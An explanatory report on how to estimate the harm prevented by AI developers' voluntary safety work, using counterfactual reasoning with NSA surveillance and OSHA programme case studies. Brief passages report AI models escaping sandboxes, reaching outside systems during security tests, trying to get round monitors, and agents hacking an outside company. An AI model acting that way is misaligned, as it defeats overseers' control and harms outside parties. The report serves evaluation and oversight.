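# How much harm did a developer's own safety work prevent? Estimating what would have happened without it

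## What does it mean to say that safety work prevented an incident?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release, monitor how people use them and restrict what they will do. Much of this safety work is voluntary, and developers often justify it by the harm it prevents. Saying that safety work prevented harm means that more harm would have occurred if the developer had not done the work and everything else had stayed the same. Statisticians call that imagined situation the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe it, so any figure for prevented harm is an estimate. Evaluators of voluntary programmes in workplace safety, chemicals and health faced the same difficulty long before AI developers did.

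In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on people who had tried to use them for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the company found these cases between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation in the report (Combs 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*), and a critic on X replied that nobody could verify such statements. A developer might make a plainer and bolder claim, that its testing and monitoring stopped six incidents last year. What would have to be true for that claim to be right?

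In this report, an *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but that someone stopped or that happened to end safely. Ordinary usage of "incident" is looser. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", including escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments) and attempts to get round monitors. Some occurred in tests that the companies had designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had not yet been linked to any known real-world harm. A developer that counted this way could claim to have stopped thousands of incidents in a year when it stopped only six under the narrower definition.

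### What the safety work consists of

An *internal safety process* is everything that a developer does voluntarily to prevent harm from its systems. A *safeguard* is one measure within it, such as a filter or a monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) outlines such a process over a model's life. Researchers first contain the model in sandboxes. When staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. After public release, the company uses safeguards against misuse at scale and procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them.

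*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. All twelve include measures against misuse of a released model. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

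Two cases from the summer of 2026 show this process. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long-running tasks, and they saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations for several weeks after its models reached outside systems during security tests. Anthropic also built a classifier that automatically detects and blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a human.

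*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this safety work as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Developers started publishing safety policies in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so, and four joined later. It can be hard to tell whether a step is voluntary. When OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its models in November 2026, it linked the step to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed it to political pressure. Whether the evaluators count as part of OpenAI's voluntary process depends on what the company would have done without that pressure, which is itself a counterfactual.

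### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

The usual notation comes from the potential outcomes framework, which *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) associates with the statistician Donald Rubin's papers of the 1970s. For one deployment, meaning one AI system used for one purpose over one year, Y1 is the harm it causes with the safety process in place, and Y0 is the harm it would cause in the same year without that process.

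If the developer has the process in place that year, we observe Y1, the outcome with the process, but never Y0, the outcome without it. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as a fundamental problem of the field, because researchers observe only one of the two outcomes for each subject. Better record-keeping does not help, because a more complete log makes Y1 more exact but Y0 remains unobserved.

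One of Anthropic's cases shows how hard Y0 can be to estimate. Its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Y1 for that request is clear enough. Y0 depends on whether the applicant would have finished the application, won the money, done the work and released something dangerous, by intent or accident. It also depends on how much the model could have helped. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were well below the point at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. For a blocked request to one of those models, Y0 may be no larger than Y1.

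Naming both outcomes makes it possible to state developers' claims exactly. The participants are the deployments that have the process.

**Averted harm** = the sum of (Y0 − Y1) over all participants

**Prevented fraction** = 1 − (total Y1 ÷ total Y0)

**Effect on participants** = averted harm ÷ number of participants

Suppose a hypothetical developer runs 100 deployments with its process and has 4 incidents, and the same 100 deployments would have had 10 without it. Averted harm is 10 − 4 = 6 incidents. The prevented fraction is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The effect on participants is 0.06 fewer incidents per deployment. Statisticians call this last quantity the average treatment effect on the treated, and they usually subtract the other way round (Y1 − Y0), so a reduction in harm appears as −0.06.

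The three figures serve different purposes. A developer ten times as large, with 40 incidents instead of 100, has the same prevented fraction but ten times the averted harm. All three also depend on what Y measures. If Y counts incidents, the leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images, which Mills mentions, has the same weight as the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company. If Y measures money lost or people hurt, a process that averts many small incidents but no large one will look much less effective.

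### Without what?

The framework requires Y0 to be well defined for every deployment, and "without the safety work" does not define it. Without it, the developer would have done something else. At least four candidates are in use, and each gives a different baseline, the number of incidents assumed for the counterfactual. The invented developer had 4 incidents with its process:

| What the developer would have done instead | Incidents then | Averted | Prevented fraction | Question answered |
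|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work at all | 25 | 21 | 84% | What does all its safety work do, required or not? |
| Only what the law requires | 10 | 6 | 60% | What does the voluntary part add? |
| The industry's usual practice | 8 | 4 | 50% | What does it achieve beyond a typical competitor? |
| Its own practice of last year | 5 | 1 | 20% | What did this year's changes add? |

A company that reports 84% prevention and a regulator that reports 20% may agree on every fact but use different baselines. The natural baseline for a claim about voluntary work is the legal minimum, because a developer that stopped its voluntary work would still have to meet it. The other three baselines are also legitimate if the developer says which one it used.

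The easiest baseline to imagine is no safety work at all, but it is also the least realistic. Google DeepMind uses something like it when it defines its capability thresholds as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". This is a sensible way to decide when protection becomes necessary. But measuring prevented harm against this baseline gives a developer too much credit, because a company with customers and legal risks would very likely have taken some precautions anyway.

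The legal minimum looks like a firmer baseline, but it depends partly on what developers choose to commit to. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union, and it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework that covers, among other things, practices that go beyond current law. However, California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. On the wording that METR quotes, a measure that a company volunteers to put into its framework becomes one that it must carry out. The legal minimum can therefore differ from one developer to the next, and a company that writes an ambitious framework raises the baseline for its own claims.

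"Usual practice" depends on which developers are counted. Nine of METR's twelve developers have conditions for halting a release, so such conditions are usual in that group. But the industry includes more than those twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. Counting them could lower the standard of usual practice, which would make every developer above it look better.

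A developer has the best data for comparisons with its own past. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in tests of how often attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, the success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The prevented fraction is therefore 1 − 0.2/54.0, or 99.6%. This figure measures success in an internal test, not harm, and it does not isolate the effect of the new safeguards because the model changed too. It also does not show how either version compares with other developers' models. Another problem is that the baseline moves whenever the developer changes its rules, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer that kept an excellent standard for years would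 report that it prevented nothing, while one that started badly could report a large prevented fraction.

Developers already state explicit baselines in their policies for a related question, how much danger a model adds. OpenAI's second risk tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. Because Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve while OpenAI's stays fixed, the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Claims about prevented harm would be easier to check if they also stated a baseline.

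### Comparing with other developers

Since nobody can see Y0, the tempting substitute is somebody else's record. Keep the legal minimum as the baseline, and suppose that other developers, who do only what the law requires, run another 100 deployments and have 16 incidents. Four numbers describe the situation, and the world shows two of them:

| | With the process | With the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
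| The developer's 100 deployments | 4 (seen) | 10 (unseen) |
| 100 deployments elsewhere | 8 (unseen) | 16 (seen) |

The safety work averted 6 incidents, but simply comparing the observed counts gives 16 − 4 = 12. The extra 6 come from *selection bias*, the error caused by comparing groups that would have differed anyway. The deployments elsewhere would have had more incidents, 16 against 10, even if everyone had done the same safety work. The bias doubles the estimate of averted harm and raises the estimated prevented fraction from 60% to 75%.

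The same split holds for any numbers. Start with the average harm elsewhere minus the average harm among participants, then subtract and add the quantity that nobody sees, the participants' average Y0:

average Y0 elsewhere − average Y1 of participants
= (average Y0 of participants − average Y1 of participants) + (average Y0 elsewhere − average Y0 of participants)
= **effect on participants + selection bias**

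In the example, that is 12 = 6 + 6 per 100 deployments. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) uses the same step in a proof for treatments made up of several parts, which are closer to what a safety process is.

The data contain only the total difference of 12. Safety work could explain all of it or none of it, and the counts would still be 4 and 16. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives an invented example of the extreme case, where smoking marijuana has no effect on how long people live. Smokers and non-smokers still differ in average lifespan, because the factors that lead people to smoke also affect their health.

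Selection bias can also make safety work look less effective than it was. If the deployments elsewhere had been less risky and produced only 4 incidents, the comparison would give 4 − 4 = 0, the sum of a real effect of 6 and a bias of −6. A developer with the most capable and dangerous models might do the most safety work and still have an unremarkable incident record.

The bottom row of the table matters to anyone who wants to make the process compulsory. In deployments without the process, it would have cut incidents from 16 to 8. Adding the 6 incidents prevented in deployments that have it gives 14 over all 200 deployments, an average effect of 0.07 per deployment, compared with 0.06 for those that have the process. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) devotes a chapter to the effect on the treated, which here means the deployments that have the process. The distinction matters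 because a claim to have prevented harm concerns those deployments, whereas a proposal for a mandate concerns the rest.

This arithmetic assumes that one deployment's outcome does not depend on whether another has the process. If users whom one developer turns away go to a competitor, some of the 16 incidents elsewhere happened there because of the process.

### One incident or a hundred

Suppose we know the exact averages for 100 deployments, which are 10 incidents without the process and 4 with it. Assume also that no deployment has more than one incident and that the process never causes one. The process then prevented six incidents among the 96 deployments in which nothing happened, but nothing distinguishes those six deployments from the other 90, which would have been quiet anyway. The chance that the process prevented an incident in any particular one of the 96 is therefore 6 in 96,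 or about 6%.

Safety work may also cause incidents. For example, a filter that refuses a security engineer's request can leave a vulnerability unpatched. If 10 incidents are expected without the safety process and 4 with it, the process may have prevented 6 and caused none, or prevented 8 and caused 2. In the second case, it would have caused half of the incidents that occurred. Averted harm is a net figure, so the averages alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for automated decisions in general, where choosing the action with the best expected outcome can still leave some individuals worse off. It introduces a Harm Rate for how often that happens and a Harm Value for how much the individual loses.

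The claims "our process averted six incidents" and "our process prevented this incident" need different evidence. A good comparison group can support the first, even if nobody can name a single averted incident. The second needs the facts of the case. When Anthropic's classifier stops a model that is trying to leave its test environment, the classifier's average performance does not settle whether this attempt would have reached a real system. That depends on whether the network was open, what the model was about to do next, and whether someone else would have caught it. Sometimes the harm would have followed so directly that there is little doubt, as when a safeguard blocks a command that would have deleted the only copy of a customer's records. More often, the harm would have depended on the later choices of people whom nobody can question.

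For an incident that did occur, the missing outcome is Y1, what would have happened with the safety work in place, and it is usually estimated by judgement. For example, *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) surveys 52 publicly reported AI incidents and classes 40 of them as fully preventable by controls such as permission checks and output filters.

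## Do counts of blocked attempts show how much harm was prevented?

A developer that wants to show that its safety work prevented harm usually starts by counting the requests it blocked, accounts it banned, operations it disrupted or vulnerabilities it fixed. These counts are easy to produce because staff can read most of them from a log. But they measure Y1, the outcome with the safety work in place. Estimating Y0, the outcome without it, takes several more numbers, which developers rarely publish.

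### What developers count

Account bans produce the largest totals. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but this doesn't show that Anthropic prevented sixteen times as much harm. The 2026 total includes breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions, and Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country counts as much as someone planning a fraud. The total would also rise if one person opened hundreds of accounts, or if Anthropic's detectors began to flag more innocent users.

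A second kind of report covers far fewer cases in far more detail. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what their users did to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques. It chose these accounts because it knew enough about them to assess the techniques properly. It banned 1.45 million accounts in just six of those months, so the 832 are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the whole. The detail still helps because it can show how far an attacker had got, and one who is already inside a network has far fewer obstacles left than one who is still choosing a target.

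Developers also count operations. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also describes every operation in it as disrupted. The word can cover both an attack stopped an hour before it began and a propaganda campaign that had run for months without finding an audience.

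OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is an example of the second kind. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote posts about data centres and American tariffs. OpenAI banned both groups and rated their impact as Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means activity on one platform with no sign of wider spread. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. These findings are more informative than a count of two banned groups, because they suggest that the harm averted was small. But the rating covers what the operations achieved before the ban, and what they might have achieved later remains a guess.

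### From a count to averted harm

The link between a count and averted harm is a chain of multiplications:

**Averted harm** = number stopped × share that were truly harmful × chance that an unblocked attempt would have succeeded × chance that no later barrier would have caught it × severity

"Succeeded" here means that the person would have been able to carry out the harmful act if nobody else had intervened. A later barrier is anything outside the safeguard that might have intervened, such as a bank's fraud check, a social network's moderators or the police. Suppose that an invented developer blocks 10,000 requests in a year:

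| Step | Value | Left after this step | What the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests stopped | 10,000 | 10,000 | Almost exact, from its logs |
| Truly harmful | 0.20 | 2,000 | Measurable, by reviewing a random sample |
| Would have succeeded | 0.05 | 100 | Partly measurable, by tests |
| No later barrier | 0.60 | 60 incidents | Mostly guesswork |
| Average severity | $50,000 | $3 million | Guesswork, guided by past incidents |

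The developer blocked 10,000 requests and averted 60 incidents. Halving each of the three multipliers used to convert blocked requests into averted incidents gives 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.025 × 0.30 = 7.5 incidents, one eighth as many. Doubling the first two and raising the third to its maximum of 1 gives 400. A developer could probably defend any of these values, so 10,000 blocked requests could mean fewer than 8 incidents averted or several hundred.

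The number of blocked attempts is the most certain part of the estimate, but it depends on what is counted. If a user rewords a refused request nineteen times and the filter blocks every version, the log shows twenty blocked attempts, though there was at most one harm to prevent. Counting people or plans instead of requests would help if the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

The share of blocked requests that were truly harmful is the easiest multiplier to measure, because reviewers can judge a random sample, although they cannot always tell a criminal's question from a security engineer's. If the true share were 20%, most samples of 500 requests would give an estimate of roughly 16.5% to 23.5%. Appeals are weaker evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform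 Security* (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, about 4%. Only 3 or 4% of banned users appealed in either period, and the rest may have been guilty or may have found it quicker to open a new account.

The chance that a blocked attempt would have succeeded is harder to establish. A developer can sometimes re-run a blocked action in a closed copy of the system to see whether it would have worked. It can also look at attempts its safeguards missed or caught late, as OpenAI did with the two influence operations. Those attempts may differ from the blocked ones, because a filter tends to catch clumsy attackers and miss skilled ones. If so, the success rate of the missed attempts will be higher than the blocked ones would have had.

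The chain also assumes that a blocked person gives up. OpenAI observed in 2025 that malicious users were adding AI to established methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) described Anthropic's cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". An attacker who is only faster with the model may well succeed without it, so the multiplier should be the difference the model makes to the chance of success. If 5% of the harmful attempts would succeed with the model's help and 4% without it, the multiplier is 0.01 and the 60 incidents fall to 12. A blocked user may also turn to another company's model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some already use several.

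Developers know least about later barriers, because these belong to other organisations, but they occasionally learn about one. For example, OpenAI linked a set of fake accounts on X to one of the two operations and found that X had apparently suspended them without any prompting from OpenAI. Severity is also uncertain, because a few very large incidents may account for most of the total harm, and an average taken from ordinary years will leave them out.

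The multipliers also depend on one another. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 harmful requests come from amateurs who would all have failed and 100 from professionals who would all have succeeded. The average chance of success is still 5%, but only the professionals reach the next step. The 0.60 must therefore be the professionals' chance of getting past a later barrier, which is probably higher than an amateur's. If a developer estimates each multiplier from a different group of users, the final result can be wrong even when each estimate is right for its group.

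Several of these corrections lower the estimate of harm prevented, but others raise it, such as allowing for rare but very large incidents or accounting for the professionals' better chance of getting past later barriers. The count itself can also be too low. It leaves out people who never try because they expect the safeguard to stop them, so it would be zero for a safeguard that deterred every attacker.

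### Fixed vulnerabilities

Some developers count the flaws they found and repaired in their own systems or in other people's software. Estimating the harm prevented takes an extra step here, because a flaw harms nobody until someone hostile finds it. Without the developer's work, nobody might have found the flaw, in which case the repair prevented nothing. Another defender might have found and repaired it first, in which case the developer's repair prevented little harm. Or an attacker might have found it first. Only this last case contributes much to the harm prevented, so the chance of independent rediscovery matters.

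Published estimates of the chance that someone else will independently find the same vulnerability differ widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a set of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that at least two parties independently find 15 to 20% within a year, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9%.

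Part of the gap arises because Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection of flaws with public disclosures, while Herr and colleagues looked for duplicates among reported flaws. Neither method detects an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet. But many of the people who report flaws are defenders, so the rediscovery rate is not the rate at which attackers find the same flaws.

If a developer fixes 100 vulnerabilities, these two estimates imply that other people would have found between 6 and 20 of them within a year. If a quarter of those people were hostile (an invented figure), attackers could have used between one and five of the flaws. But one flaw in popular software can expose thousands of victims, so preventing even a single attack may matter more than everything else in a developer's report. Both estimates predate AI systems that can search large amounts of code for flaws. If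 attackers and defenders run similar models over the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often, and each repair will prevent more harm.

### The 54 terrorist plots

The best-documented test of a count of blocked attempts comes from American intelligence. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed two programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it collected the content of selected foreigners' calls and messages abroad.

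Officials defended the programmes with a count of cases, and ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how their description of it changed. On 18 June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the programmes had provided leads that helped prevent over 50 "potential terrorist events" in more than 20 countries. A week later he said the programmes had contributed to the government's understanding in 54 cases and "in many cases" helped disrupt plots. In July he told a conference that 42 of the 54 were plots and 12 were cases of material support, such as sending money, but a slide at the same talk read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

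Politicians dropped the remaining qualifications. Mike Rogers, who chaired the committee, told the House that the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. Another congressman, James Lankford, credited the telephone records alone and placed all 54 plots in the United States. In October, Alexander agreed under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States.

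The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to the classified files, then went through the cases. In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), published that January, the members found that only 12 of the 54 involved the telephone records at all. For each of the 12 they asked what the records had achieved and whether investigators could have got a similar result by more targeted means, such as a subpoena for one suspect's calls. This amounts to estimating Y0 with a stated baseline, the powers that the government would still have had. They sorted the cases into seven kinds of success, and some cases counted under more than one:

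| What the telephone records did | Cases | The board's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 | Some value in directing effort elsewhere |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 | The FBI nearly always had the information already |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 | None helped to disrupt an attack |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
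| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | |
| Led to the discovery of a plot | 0 | |
| Led to the disruption of a plot | 0 | |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation".

The one suspect in the fourth row was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group Al Shabab. The NSA linked his number to one it was tracking in Somalia. But the FBI had investigated him before, his number had already come up in other open investigations, and he was not planning an attack. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, an analysis by the think tank New America, found that the FBI waited two months after the tip before monitoring his calls, although officials had argued that the database saved time.

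Two of the five board members disputed the test. Rachel Brand argued that a preventive programme need not already have been the key factor in stopping an attack, because its value might appear only when the next large plot came. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the board's focus was too narrow, because a tool that helps investigators set priorities or confirm other intelligence is also useful. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

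Officials had made a similar argument to Brand's, comparing the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having before any fire. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board replied that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, on the New York subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day and in Times Square. These failures are evidence against the insurance argument but do not refute it, because a review of past cases can show only that the programme has made no difference so far, and Brand's claim was about a rarer event that had not yet happened.

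### A case review that supported the claim

Six months later the same five members reviewed the other programme and judged it much more favourably. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes about 20 cases in which the surveillance supported an existing investigation and about 30 in which it was the first source to reveal unknown terrorists or plots. By a rough count, these cases led to well over a hundred arrests.

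Both reports discuss the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. That September, the NSA was monitoring the email of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan under Section 702 when someone in the United States wrote to the courier urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he and others planned to carry out the attack. He learned that agents were watching him, abandoned the plan and went home, and the FBI arrested him soon afterwards. The telephone records collected under Section 215 supplied one new number, for an accomplice the FBI already knew about. The board therefore gave the Section 215 programme no credit for stopping the attack, and concluded that the plot might have succeeded without the Section 702 tip. Officials had counted the case as a success for surveillance in general, and only a review of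 the sequence of events could show which programme had mattered.

Even this finding depends on what investigators could have done without the programme. ProPublica cites an Associated Press examination noting that the FBI could already monitor the email accounts of people linked to terrorism before the laws of 2007 and 2008. The board accepted that traditional court orders for each target might have worked in some cases, but said these orders often took weeks and limited how many people the government could watch, so investigators might have missed important messages. This suggests that the programme helped, but does not show how many attacks it averted. The 30 cases do not show that either, because some of the plots would have collapsed on their own. In what officials presented as a plot against the New York Stock Exchange, one suspect had written a short report from public information,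 and his contact in Yemen tore it up.

New America, whose researchers had no access to the files, reached a less favourable result. It examined 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism since 2001 and asked what had started each investigation. The telephone records had an identifiable role in at most 1.8% of the cases, and Section 702 surveillance played a part in 4.4%. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because about 40 of the board's Section 702 cases involved only people and plots abroad, and such cases would rarely appear in a list of American prosecutions. Also, in 28% of New America's cases, public records did not show how the investigation had begun.

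An AI developer could have outsiders review a sample of its blocked attempts in the same way, but they would usually have less evidence. The board could judge the Zazi case because the investigation continued after the first tip. Agents searched apartments in Queens and found bomb components, and Zazi confessed. When a developer bans an account, it normally can't see what the user does next, and nobody finds out what the user was able or willing to do.

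## Why do volunteers look safer than their safety work makes them?

A developer that cannot say what its blocked users would have done can instead try to estimate Y0 by counting only the harm that occurred and comparing its record with that of organisations that did less. Evaluators of *opt-in programmes*, which organisations choose to join, have made this comparison for decades. It usually overstates the benefit of joining because of *self-selection*, meaning that organisations that choose to join differ from those that stay out, apart from any effect of joining. One American programme has published such comparisons for years, and government auditors have examined it repeatedly.

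### 3,605 injuries "avoided"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. A factory, depot or office applies to join, and a few OSHA staff spend about four days there checking its safety system and injury records. Members no longer face routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors, counted 2,174 member sites with over 885,000 workers in 2008.

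OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 members outside construction and reports that they "avoided an estimated 3,605" recordable injuries, which are injuries employers have to log. Their injury rates were on average 53% below the rates the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for their industries. In effect, OSHA works out how many injuries each site would have had at its industry's average rate and subtracts the injuries the site reported. A site with 300 workers in an industry with 2 injuries per 100 workers would have 6 expected injuries, so if it reported 3, OSHA would count 3 as avoided. OSHA therefore uses the industry average as Y0.

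The total number of avoided injuries changes for reasons that have little to do with the programme. OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2021 Injury and Illness Rates* gave 4,035, and the *Voluntary Protection Programs* summary for 2022 gave 4,482. For 2023, OSHA reported 4,794. The 2024 total was a quarter lower, although the number of sites had fallen by only 7%. Members may have had more injuries, but the total would also fall if other firms in their industries became safer.

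The bigger problem is that a low injury rate is a condition of entry. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), a fixed site can join at the main level, Star, only if its three-year injury rate is below its industry's average for at least one of the three latest years. A site above the average can join at a lower level, Merit, if it has a credible plan to get below the average within two years, but only two sites in the 2024 evaluation were at that level. Because OSHA mostly admits sites whose rates are already below average, its comparison of members with their industries' averages would show avoided injuries even if membership did nothing.

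### A programme that does nothing

A hypothetical industry shows the size of the error. Half of its sites average 2 injuries a year and the other half average 6, so the industry mean is 4. A voluntary programme admits every site that had 3 or fewer injuries last year, but has no effect on safety.

Injuries vary by chance from year to year. The standard model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when they occur independently at a fixed average rate. The probabilities of having 3 or fewer injuries are:

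low-rate site: e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33) = 0.857

high-rate site: e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 18 + 36) = 0.151

With 500 sites of each kind, the programme admits about 429 low-rate sites and 76 high-rate sites that had a lucky year. About 85% of members are therefore low-rate sites, and the expected number of injuries next year is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.6 per site. Comparing this with the industry mean of 4 credits the programme with preventing 1.4 injuries per site, a 35% reduction. That is about 700 injuries a year across all members, although the programme prevented none.

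A stricter or better-informed entry rule makes a useless programme look more effective. The real programme uses three years of injury data. If the invented one admitted sites whose three-year average was below 4, it would sort them more accurately. About 95% of its members would be low-rate sites, and the membership as a whole would average 2.2 injuries, 45% below the industry mean.

These percentages depend on how much the sites differ, and I chose the 2 and the 6 for convenience. If every site had the same underlying risk, the entry rule would select only lucky sites, their luck would not last, and the comparison would correctly show no effect. The example also does not show that VPP is useless. If the invented programme prevented a quarter of its members' injuries, cutting them from 2.6 to 1.95 per site, the true effect would be 0.65 avoided injuries per site, but OSHA's method would give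 2.05, more than three times as many.

### Good years and bad years

The high-rate sites that slipped in show *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually good or bad year to be followed by a more ordinary one. Its effect on an evaluation depends on which years the evaluator compares. All four results below describe the same useless programme with the one-year entry rule:

| Comparison | Injuries per site | Apparent effect |
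|---|---|---|
| Members in the year after admission, with the industry mean | 2.6 and 4.0 | 1.4 avoided (35%) |
| Members in the year that qualified them, with the industry mean | 1.7 and 4.0 | 2.3 avoided (57%) |
| Members in the year after admission, with their qualifying year | 2.6 and 1.7 | 0.9 caused (52%) |
| Rejected sites in the year after rejection, with the year before | 5.4 and 6.3 | 0.9 avoided (14%) |

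The third row would make the programme look harmful, because the members qualified in a year when they were luckier than usual. The fourth row shows that if the programme had recruited the worst sites instead, they would have improved by 14% without any help. Similarly, an AI developer that overhauls its safety process after a summer with unusually many incidents will probably have fewer the following year, whether or not the overhaul works.

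OSHA's own data may show the pattern in the third row. *Evaluation of the Voluntary Protection Program* (Simon, Wells and Abraham, 2005) reports results from a survey of VPP members that Gallup conducted for the agency. The average was 2.94 injuries per 100 workers in the year before admission and 3.73 in the first year after it, then fell gradually to 3.10 by the fifth year. The initial 27% rise is more likely to be regression to the mean than an effect of joining, but the two averages come from different sets of sites, so it could also reflect which sites supplied figures.

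The same survey found that rates had fallen steeply before admission, from 6.36 four years earlier. Simon and colleagues attributed the early peak to more thorough injury recording at sites preparing to apply, and the later fall to better safety systems. But a site whose rate stayed high could not have joined at Star level, so it would rarely have appeared in the survey. Any group chosen for low rates at the end of a period will tend to show a decline over that period.

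OSHA lets small sites calculate their rate from the lowest three of their last four years. Dropping the worst year makes an admitted site look safer than it is, so its rate will tend to rise later.

Regression to the mean also complicates claims about inspections. Inspectors often visit workplaces after a serious accident, and Levine (2012) pointed out in testimony to a House committee that a later fall in injuries may not be due to the inspection.

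### Who joins, who leaves and what they record

Written entry rules are only one reason members differ from other firms. Even a programme open to all would attract firms that were already careful, because they have less to change in order to join. VPP adds to this difference by requiring a safety system that has worked for at least a year before Star approval and no wilful violations in the previous five years. Whatever made those sites careful, perhaps a cautious manager or a strong union, would have kept their injuries low without membership, so crediting the programme with those low rates raises the estimate of how much harm it prevented.

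Other firms join because they have the most to gain, which can make the estimate too low. The same can happen with a developer whose models are unusually dangerous. A plant with more dangerous machinery than its competitors has more injuries to prevent and more reason to want help. The chemical industry had more VPP sites than any other in 2008. OSHA compares each site with its own industry, which accounts for differences between chemical plants and offices but not for differences among chemical plants.

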